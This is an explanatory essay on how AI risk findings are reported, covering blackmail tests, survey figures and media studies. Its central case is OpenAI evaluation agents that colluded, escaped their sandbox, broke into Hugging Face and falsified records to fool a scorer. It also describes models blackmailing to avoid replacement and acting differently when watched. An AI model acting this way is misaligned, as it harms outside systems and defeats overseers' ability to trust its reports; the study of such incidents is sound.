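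The same finding lost more of its conditions as it travelled:

| Version | Setting | Other options | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's highlights, as reprinted by beSpacific | "Hypothetical corporate environments" | None, harm was "the only way" | "In at least some cases" |
| Opening of TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) | "Simulated corporate environments" | Not mentioned, but the models faced "sufficient pressure" | Models "will choose" harm |
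| Headline of Analytics Vidhya's *AI Will Blackmail, Snitch, Even Kill For Its Hidden Agendas* (2025) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | AI "will" |

TechTalks summarised the study fairly, although "will choose" is stronger than "in at least some cases". The Analytics Vidhya headline reverses the instructions. The models' agendas were business goals that the fictional companies had given them, so they weren't hidden. The only people the models could have killed were also fictional. Analytics Vidhya is a data-science website, and its headline doesn't show how larger outlets covered the study.

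Even an exact figure can mislead when it is reported without the scenario. If a model resorts to blackmail in 80 out of 100 runs of a test, the 80 percent rate applies to that test's scenario. Estimating how often the model would blackmail someone in a real office also requires knowing how often an AI assistant learns that it is about to be replaced, discovers a secret about the person responsible and has no other way to object. If that happened in one in a million deployments, and the model behaved exactly as it did in the test, there would be 0.8 cases of blackmail per million deployments. Nobody has measured how often the situation arises or how often the model would resort to blackmail in it outside a test. Critics of such tests most doubt the assumption that the model would behave the same way.

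In support of the tests, the body of the Analytics Vidhya article reports that the models held back when they knew they were being tested and "only went rogue when they figured they were in the real world". If that is right, an artificial test could make a model look safer than it is. But the evidence for what a model "figured" is the text it wrote, and researchers disagree about how accurately such text reflects the process that produced its actions.

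### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent, a copy of a model working alone on a task, was meant to be isolated from the internet and the other agents. Many of them found a way to exchange messages, got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and it announced this the next day.

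OpenAI (2026) titled its announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title doesn't mention an attacker, and a hurried reader could think something had gone wrong in a joint project between the two companies.

On 26 August two much longer accounts came out. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 pages for OpenAI's own report and 91 for an analysis by Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Editors drew different stories from them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was about the company's staff missing or failing to act on earlier signs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* headline traced the agents' behaviour back to May, and the article stressed that OpenAI considered the break-in a failure of alignment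 as much as of security. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* focused on the agents. All three are consistent with the reports, but the first draws attention to careless staff, the second to flawed training and the third to scheming machines.

The agents' instructions are hard to fit into a headline. Their task was to attack a piece of software, so it is misleading to suggest that they started hacking unprompted. But dismissing the incident because the agents "were told to hack" also leaves out part of the instructions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were allowed to exploit only one specified weakness in the software and were warned that any other approach would fail.

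OpenAI's technical report describes conditions that make the incident look less typical. The company had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it let some agents work for far longer than its products allow. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of those that the agents discussed with one another. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

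For these reasons OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events. The combination may have been rare, but the same report shows that the individual events were not so rare. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. During some of the training that produced the main model, cheating and out-of-bounds probing became more frequent, and OpenAI's scoring had sometimes rewarded them. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, staff noticed suspicious activity, traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. A summary that kept only the word "outlier" would omit all this. Leaving out conditions can therefore make an incident sound more reassuring as well as more frightening.

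The share of agents that joined the attack also depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700, at most a few percent of the total, joined the attack. But among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, METR found that over 90 percent quickly joined in. Together, these figures suggest that such behaviour is uncommon among agents working alone but spreads easily once they are in contact. The spread matters more for anyone who plans to run many agents together.

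### What the agents were after

The accounts differ most on the models' motive. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* said they had broken in "to steal solutions". OpenAI gave the same explanation and kept to it in its August report. The report described the agents' behaviour as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task as intended, and compared what they attempted at Hugging Face to stealing the solution.

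METR's investigators concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out a general method for producing the correct answer to any of their tasks, so most of them had no need to steal one. They didn't simply submit the answers because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's scorer didn't actually make.

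The two explanations overlap. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, lists finding solutions to particular tasks among the agents' other reasons for joining in a summary of the full report. Reporters who wrote in July about stolen answers were passing on the best account available at the time. Cotra, another investigator, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she believed the same thing until she saw the data.

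Still, the difference matters for a warning about loss of control, because a student who works out how to deceive the examiner may get away with much more than one who only steals the answers. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it reviewed contained falsified records of what the agent had done. The tests were small and obvious, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. But Cotra notes that people would have to rely on the same records.

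Fortune's July article also had a section headed "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". It quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent hadn't been trying to break things. He may well have been right about that, but METR later found that agents had recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical before they joined it. At least one wrote that the activity was malicious and stayed out. An agent can produce text that identifies its actions as forbidden even if it has no wish to do damage.

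METR's account also has weaknesses. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they could examine, agreed on seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report. One reader argued in a comment on the LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* that no other industry would call such a report independent. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that these copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying and may have made the agents look better than they were.

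The finding about motive rests on what the agents did as well as what they wrote. They kept working on the scorer after they had a method for producing the answers, which would be strange if they only wanted the answers.

The sentence about the investigation most likely to be quoted comes from Cotra's own blog, not the report. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". When readers asked how AI could take over within another six months, she expanded the post to explain that by then agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that a takeover might follow. The 50 percent was her impression of how far the behaviour had changed, but without the first half of the sentence it is easy to mistake for both a probability and a date.

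### Apes, anecdotes and missing controls

A year before the break-in, Summerfield and his co-authors criticized research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They compared the research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that itself tests AI models, and say they want better evidence because they take the risks seriously.

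The best-known ape was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers treated this as a phrase she had invented. They didn't ask how often she produced meaningless pairs of signs, so they couldn't tell whether this one was luck. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to prove that his own chimpanzee could use language, recorded every exchange and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the animal. Its longest "sentence" was 16 signs amounting to repeated requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after he published his results.

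Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in AI research. Their main example is the report that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out machines. *The New York Times* included the story in an article about how AI could destroy humanity. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, which couldn't do so itself.

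They also object that many studies have no control condition, a version of the experiment that differs only in the feature being tested. For instance, some researchers tell a model to solve as many problems as it can and also to shut itself down, and report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavered just as much, the first result would show that models handle conflicting orders badly, a less newsworthy finding.

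Summerfield and colleagues also complain that researchers haven't agreed on what would count as scheming, as opposed to following a badly written instruction. They object to describing results with words such as "pretending", which occurs 137 times in one Anthropic paper. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly but isn't likely to rob anyone after the show. Still, they praise the same Anthropic paper for its control condition, and they concede that their comparison with chimpanzees is imperfect because chimpanzees were not becoming more capable every few months.

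### What a contrived test can find

Anthropic said it built artificial scenarios to identify risky behaviour before it caused real harm. Carmakers crash cars into walls for a similar reason. People accept that these crashes are staged and don't read the results as a forecast of next year's accidents. If a failure would be rare and very harmful, waiting to count cases in ordinary use is a bad way to learn about it.

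Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to worst cases, but argue that a single case doesn't reveal whether a behaviour is a stable tendency or an accident. A tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be a cheat or may have misjudged one shot, and an observer would need to watch more matches to know which. The comparison with crash tests is also weak because a car obeys the same physics in the laboratory as on the road, while nobody knows whether a model behaves the same way in an invented office as in a real one.

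The break-in at Hugging Face settles part of this argument, because it shows that AI systems can take forbidden routes to a goal outside fictional scenarios. The servers were real, nobody had written a story to lead the agents towards Hugging Face, and the instructions ruled out what they did. This was not the only case. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

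The incident also weakens the objection that the blackmail scenarios were too contrived to matter. Anthropic's researchers deliberately left the models no acceptable way to succeed. OpenAI's impossible tasks accidentally had much the same effect, and the company says it can't ensure that every training problem has a proper solution. An artificial condition in a test may therefore arise unintentionally in real use.

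However, the break-in doesn't confirm the self-preservation that the blackmail tests seemed to show. In those tests, some models acted to avoid being replaced, but at OpenAI, some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. It is also unclear how far the agents were following instructions. After they found the message board, they received assignments from other agents, and METR notes that they may have treated these as orders, since OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases.

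The controls that Summerfield and colleagues asked for are mostly missing here too. OpenAI had closed off access to the model behind about 95 percent of the participating agents, so the investigators couldn't rerun it with solvable tasks or without the message board to find out which condition mattered. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is OpenAI's own measurement, which found a hundredfold drop under ChatGPT's normal settings.

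METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, including how the motives behind them arose in training. Terrace similarly began recording every exchange with his chimpanzee. Companies would also have to publish how many comparable runs ended without an incident for anyone to calculate how often incidents occur.

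## What news coverage of AI risk contains

It is hard to judge how the press covers AI because, as with incidents, the alarming cases are easy to collect and few people count the rest. In September 2026, Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* accused the technology press of spreading "a highly convenient panic" and listed three headlines, two from *Wired* and one from *Gizmodo*. All three were about researchers who fear that AI could kill everyone or has reached a dangerous moment. We can't tell from three headlines whether such stories made up 2 percent or 50 percent of that month's AI coverage.

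Researchers use content analysis to measure what proportion of articles fit each of a set of categories. They collect articles by a fixed rule, such as taking every article from certain newspapers during one year with "artificial intelligence" in the headline. Coders then read the articles and record which categories each one fits. Usually two or more coders label some of the same articles independently, to check that the categories are clearly defined. A common measure of their agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

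The results depend on how researchers select and code articles. A search for "AI safety" would turn up more talk of extinction than a search for "AI". If coders record only whether a subject appears, an article with one sentence about extinction counts the same as an article entirely about it. Content analysis also can't show how coverage affected readers, who may believe a frightening story, laugh at it or skip it. Sanguinetti (2025), in *The coverage of AI in the news media*, reviewed 55 studies and found a lack of research connecting coverage with public opinion, although several of the studies called for it.

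### Fifth out of six

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched a database of world news for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that mentioned any of 41 AI-related terms. They removed blogs and unreliable outlets and lost most of the remaining articles to paywalls and dead links, which left 42,853 articles from 27 countries. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, list the harms each article mentioned. It found at least one in 16,312 articles, or 38 percent.

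| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, election disinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual images made without consent, help with building weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control, misalignment |
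| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

Existential risk ranked fifth of six types of risk, appearing in about 1,180 articles, or just under 3 percent of the sample. The share would probably be higher among articles mainly about AI, since some of the other articles may have mentioned AI only in passing. The ranking leaves out six more types of risk, most of which GPT-4o could not identify reliably enough.

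Even for the types in the table, GPT-4o made many mistakes. Two of the authors had labelled 1,060 harms by hand with almost perfect agreement (an alpha of 0.97). The authors kept only the types for which GPT-4o found at least 70 percent of the hand-labelled harms. For some of these types, though, only about 60 to 65 percent of the harms that GPT-4o picked out belonged there. Such errors can partly cancel out. If the articles contained 100 statements about existential risk, and GPT-4o found 70 of them and wrongly added 38 others, it would report 108. That total is nearly right, although more than a third of the statements counted don't belong in it. The shares in the table may therefore be roughly correct, but the gap of one percentage point between content safety and existential risk is too small to mean much.

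Outlets on the right mentioned existential risk more often than outlets on the left (9.1 versus 6.8 percent) and environmental risk less often (0.7 versus 2.4 percent). Europe and the Middle East had the highest share of articles on existential risk, at 9 percent, and Africa had the lowest.

The same three researchers looked more closely at American politics in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covers the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same period. They found 12,385 articles that reported harms and sorted the harms by a different list of risks, on which GPT-4o matched their own labels much better. This list puts extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with chatbots whose safeguards are easy to get around. That category appeared in 20 percent of the American articles, behind socioeconomic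 and environmental harms (37.3 percent) and misuse (31.1 percent). Because the category is so broad, the 20 percent can't be read as the share of articles about dangerous superintelligence.

Within this category, American outlets on the left tended to write about what AI does badly, while those on the right tended to write about what it might become able to do, including wiping out humanity. Allaham and colleagues support this contrast with examples rather than counts, and right-wing outlets supplied only 5.8 percent of the American articles, or about 460.

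Misuse appeared in 43.1 percent of the articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2 percent of those from left-wing ones, but the two groups described different kinds of misuse. The right-wing outlets wrote about the government using AI to suppress conservative opinions, while the left-wing outlets wrote about AI spreading far-right propaganda.

### Everyday stories, before and after ChatGPT

Studies of AI coverage as a whole, rather than coverage of risk alone, find even less doom. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covers 208 articles mainly about AI, published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles, with intercoder reliability (alpha) generally above 0.80. Benefits outweighed costs in 46 percent of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37 percent.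 *The Wall Street Journal* was the most favourable, with 58 percent of its articles stressing benefits, compared with 29 percent at *The Washington Post*.

The most common complaint, which appeared in 53 percent of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned massive job losses. About 9 percent fell into a category for unforeseen risks or a "run-away train". This is closer to loss of control, but the category could cover much else. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and journalists who used it tended to criticise the idea as unrealistic. In 2020, the scholars interviewed by Chubb and colleagues wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI. Vicsek and colleagues note that these newspapers were mostly printing such stories.

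Their sample ends five months before the release of ChatGPT, so it doesn't include the same newspapers' coverage of the 2023 open letters. But their general finding fits the wider literature. Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors reviewed 30 studies and found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing", as Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Sanguinetti's larger and later review also finds that coverage was mostly positive and framed in economic terms, and that it became more critical as people began to use the technology. The findings are less clear for coverage after ChatGPT's release. Some of the studies he reviewed describe British coverage as sensational and Spanish coverage as distrustful.

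*Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski, 2022) found that German news coverage of AI rarely features science fiction themes such as killer robots and tends to stress AI's economic benefits. The study is part of a monitoring project that has analysed 34 of Germany's biggest outlets every month since 2021. *MeMo:KI*, the project's page at the research institute CAIS, also describes a mainly economic focus. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues) examined 818 images from AI coverage in six German print media in 2019 and 2022–23 and found that people appeared more prominently than robots.

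In *Less hype, more drama*, João C. Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen doubt that "hype" is the right word for news coverage of AI. They read the AI coverage of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the two best-known warnings of 2023. They found that journalists in all three countries presented AI as certain to transform society, though nobody knows how. In the coverage, governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over the outcome, and the journalists become actors in the story themselves. Magalhães and Smit call this a "mediated technological drama". Comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change were common in all three papers.

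Seeing the coverage as a drama helps explain how it can be full of foreboding without predicting extinction, since disaster is only one possible ending. But this is an interpretation of recurring themes and doesn't measure how many articles mention extinction. Magalhães also argues that the journalists ended up serving the interests of the big technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and that they could have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. Presenting AI as inevitable is a problem for anyone who wants to slow it down, because readers who believe this may see little point in trying.

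### Why the news can still seem full of doom

Many people believe that the news is full of AI doom, and they may have good reason to, because the number of articles about extinction can grow quickly even while their share of AI coverage stays small. Sanguinetti cites two studies that compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after, and both found that the number of articles on AI rose about sixfold. If 2% of AI articles mentioned extinction in both periods, a reader who came across two such articles in the first period would have come across about twelve in the second.

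Frightening articles also seem to attract more readers. A *Guardian* journalist said that his piece on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as the one on its best cases, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. This is only one comparison, from a tweet he has since deleted. If 7 articles in 100 were about extinction and each had five times as many readers as an ordinary article, they would account for 35 of every 128 readings, or 27 percent. A content analysis that counts each article once would put extinction coverage at 7 percent.

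Headlines can be gloomier than the articles beneath them. Freethink cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which just 13 percent were about positive uses of AI. The other 87 percent could include headlines about students cheating on essays as well as headlines about the end of the world, so complaints about "negative" coverage may refer to different articles than complaints about "doom".

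None of these studies covers September 2026, so they can't show whether the news was full of doom in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. That impression may well be correct for those weeks, even if it was wrong for 2022.

### Whom reporters quote

Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whether the people quoted in an article had a stake in the AI product under discussion. They counted university researchers developing the product as having a stake.

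| People quoted | Number of articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Quoting an outsider may make an article more critical, but the subject could also determine both the sources and the tone. A reporter writing about a promising new medical tool will call the people who made it, while one investigating a biased hiring program may find that only its critics want to talk. Critics were rare in these papers, and activists appeared in just eight of the 208 articles.

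Earlier coverage shows the same pattern. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, describes the institute's 2018 study of British coverage. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

### One worrier and one sceptic

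When experts disagree, reporters often quote one person from each side. This can create "false balance", a term best known from coverage of climate change, where the habit misled the public. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agreed that human activity was warming the planet, but a studio debate between one of them and one dissenter made the field look evenly divided.

AI experts disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun on opposite sides. Inviting only one of them onto a programme would suggest an agreement that doesn't exist, so giving both sides airtime is fairer here than it was in the climate debate.

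Audiences can't tell from a debate between two people how many experts agree with each side. If 90 out of 100 researchers were worried and 10 were not, a producer would invite one of each, and would do the same if the numbers were reversed. To show the proportions, the reporter would have to cite a survey.

Equal time also makes sense only for the parts of a story that are in dispute. Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but estimates of the chance of extinction vary widely. A reporter would repeat the mistake from the climate debate by inviting someone to deny the break-in, and would make the opposite mistake by presenting Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent as an established finding.

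Some critics don't fit on either side. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objected in September to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The article argues that journalists believe people from the industry, whether hopeful or afraid, and either ignore the critics or put them in what Bender calls the "sceptics box". In a passage quoted by Science and Culture Today, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, calls the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030 absurd, but also says that AI is already causing harm and that many of its risks are real. On a panel about extinction, he would have to play the sceptic, and viewers might conclude that he sees no danger.

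Asking both sides equally demanding questions may matter more than giving them equal time. Prospect describes an interview on the BBC's *Newsnight* in which Hinton said that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked what Hinton would have to see to lower his own estimate to 1 percent. Interviewers should ask sceptics what they would have to see to raise theirs. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a group that campaigns against AI's harms, Jones (2026) similarly complains that journalists repeated the round numbers and seldom asked for evidence.

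### An industry megaphone

In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the journalist Karl Bode (2026) blames the whole episode on an alliance between the press and the industry. He argues that technology companies persuaded reporters to spread doomsday claims without evidence, which helped the companies exaggerate what their software can do and prepare the ground for laws that protect them. News organisations, he says, got clicks without having to challenge the wealthy and powerful.

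The content analyses support part of Bode's argument. Journalists have relied heavily on industry sources for years, and Nielsen concludes that they often take claims about what AI can do at face value. But in the studies he cites, this reliance accompanied favourable business news, and Bode's argument requires that it also produced frightening news. That could have happened in September 2026, when the head of Anthropic was himself warning about AI, but nobody has yet counted the sources in that month's articles.

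Bode also makes Coxon's warning easier to dismiss. He writes that the press told people software had gained human-level awareness, but Coxon's warning didn't depend on that. He also mocks Coxon for having spent only four months at Anthropic, without mentioning Coxon's earlier work at OpenAI.

### Who pays for the warnings

Freethink's complaint is almost the opposite of Bode's. The article argues that reporters pass on warnings without mentioning the two overlapping movements behind them. The rationality movement, which grew up around online forums such as LessWrong, tries to improve people's reasoning. Followers of effective altruism try to work out where money and effort will do the most good. The movements' biggest funders have been three rich men, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, and the article holds them responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned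 with existential risk from AI. It says reporters should ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the work.

These are good questions, and reporters could answer them briefly. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, received more than half a billion dollars through a cryptocurrency donation in 2021, according to Freethink. From this, readers would learn that the institute can afford a long campaign, but not whether it is right. Reporters should ask the same questions about sceptics, because someone who calls the danger imaginary may own shares in an AI company.

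The studies don't show whether reporters usually leave out a source's membership in a movement or dependence on a donor. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether sources had a stake in an AI product, but not these other ties. A later study could record and count them.

Freethink draws too sharp a line between the two camps when it claims that optimists build AI while "doomsayers" try to stop them by any means necessary. Many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* build AI for a living. The article itself quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that ideas from the site heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, Freethink and Bode may be describing different stages of the same process, in which the movements developed the warning and company leaders who had absorbed it later gave it a much larger audience. An article that mentioned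 only the donors or only the companies would leave out part of that history.

### Short on answers

On 22 September 2026, *The Irish Times* ran a column by Hugh Linehan headlined *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* Its subheading read that media coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers".

Several studies in Sanguinetti's review describe coverage as polarised, and one calls it practical but shallow. But Sanguinetti also reports that journalists wrote more explanatory pieces and consulted more experts after ChatGPT was released, because their audiences wanted to understand it.

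Most content analyses don't measure whether an article helps readers judge a claim. GPT-4o could list an article under existential risk if it contained a single sentence about human extinction, without any explanation of how that might happen. To test Linehan's complaint, coders would have to record whether each article specifies the danger, explains how the harm would occur, gives the source of any probability and states whether an independent expert agrees.

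Better reporting can't answer some questions about AI risk, such as the true probability that AI will cause human extinction, because nobody knows the answers. A reporter can still explain which steps of the argument are supported by evidence and which are guesses, though this takes a few more sentences than giving a percentage.

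## How AI researchers receive the warnings

Two surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other on how many fear extinction. In one, about half of respondents put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe disaster at 10 percent or more. In the other, 3 percent named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. People who give warnings tend to quote the first figure, while people who find the warnings overblown tend to quote the second.

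### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, about 15 percent of those invited. The general version of the survey's extinction question asked for the probability of "future AI advances" one day "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent.

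Other respondents estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI systems would lead to the same outcome, and their median was 10 percent. This higher figure is odd, because a disaster from losing control of AI is also a disaster caused by AI, so it can't be the more likely of the two. No individual gave inconsistent answers, since different people answered the two versions of the question. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to picture, whereas the general question left people to think of a cause themselves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4 percent for a third version, which covered only the next 100 years.

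AI Impacts ran the latest edition of its survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, during the wave of warnings. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers emailed 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 people remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was now 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent.

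The median had doubled in about a year, but the mean had risen by only two points, so a headline saying that researchers think AI has become twice as dangerous would be wrong. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few answers change. If 49 researchers out of 100 answer 10 percent or more and the next highest answers are all 5 percent, the median is 5 percent. If two of those who said 5 now say 10, the median becomes 10 percent, although the other 98 haven't changed their answers. The real figures were close to such a tipping point. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2024 it was 51 percent for the three versions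 of the extinction question combined.

The figure for the general question had now reached 10 percent, the same as the control question's figure a year earlier. The combined results don't show whether the control question still drew higher answers in 2024. Their mean of 18.2 percent is almost the same as the mean for the general question alone, but high answers to one of the other versions could have offset low answers to the other.

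Researchers are also further apart than the middle answer suggests. The commentator Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents to the December 2024 survey said 1 percent or less and a quarter said 25 percent or more. But 72 percent of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, or much more, so his conclusion that the field can't agree on anything goes too far. Respondents were split on the speed of development. Over the next five years, 34 percent would be most optimistic if AI advanced faster than now, 34 percent if it advanced more slowly, and 29 percent if it kept its present pace.

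### Asking for one worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain and varied their views are. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people with papers in an online archive to take their own survey. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which matches the number who started the survey. About 5 percent finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 answers.

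A total of 3,718 people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted each answer into up to three topics. Malicious use was the most common topic, at 10.6 percent of answers, followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the impact on jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk ranked sixteenth, at 3.4 percent, or about 126 people.

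The ranking depends on how finely the team divided the topics. "Alignment and control" and "disempowerment" were separate topics, with 4 percent and 1 percent of answers. If no answer fell under more than one of these topics or existential threat, the three together would make up 8.4 percent and rank fourth. But merging topics would also raise the ranking of other worries. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some form of malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use. Karanam, who did most of the coding, also notes that the 3 percent for existential threat was about the same in universities and in industry.

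The full title of Karanam's paper includes a question and the answer "Our survey suggests not". The survey doesn't support that answer, because it asked respondents only for their greatest worry. Someone who chose misinformation may also be quite concerned about extinction, but couldn't say so in response to that question.

### How both results can be true

The same researchers could give very different results in the AI Impacts and UCL surveys without contradicting themselves. If 100 researchers all gave AI a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction and were all sure that it was already spreading misinformation, the median in the AI Impacts survey would be 5 percent. In the UCL survey, all 100 might name misinformation, and existential risk would score zero.

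AI Impacts found a similar pattern within a single group of people. Its December 2024 survey also asked respondents how much concern they thought various harms that AI might do in the next thirty years deserved. According to Portfolio, 83 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77 percent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46 percent said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. The respondents who produced the 10 percent median therefore also put misinformation first, though 46 percent is still a large share for a danger that critics call a fringe obsession.

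Multiplying each harm by its probability would produce a different ranking. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people means an expected 400 million deaths, which is hard for any other item on the list to match. Those who give the warnings could say that researchers who accept the 5 percent and worry more about fake videos haven't thought it through. A critic could reply that the researchers don't believe the 5 percent and wrote it down because a survey asked for a number. The ranking may also reflect the general question's lack of a deadline, since a respondent may have meant the twenty-third century. People also tend to worry most about things they see every week and might be able to do something about.

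Many researchers expect great benefits as well as great risks. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao and co-authors of 2,352 AI scientists. The largest group, 40.9 percent, thought both were high. Among the UCL respondents, 87 percent thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks. A researcher who expects both could sign a statement on extinction and continue building models.

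### A median on television

In November 2026, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said on TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State, that the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey sees roughly "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all if we keep building it".

The number matches the December 2024 edition, and Scher kept the word "median". But on television he left out "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so he presented the whole figure as a risk of death. A researcher who gives extinction a 4 percent chance and a permanent loss of human power another 6 percent would have answered 10 percent in the survey.

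Scher also added "if we keep building it", which was not in the question. For anyone who lowered their answer to 10 percent because governments might halt AI development in time, this addition makes Scher's figure too low. For others, the missing words make it too high. Nobody can work out the right figure for his sentence from the published answers, because respondents didn't estimate it.

Half the AI researchers who answered a survey see at least a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity or permanently taking away its power, a finding short enough to state on television.

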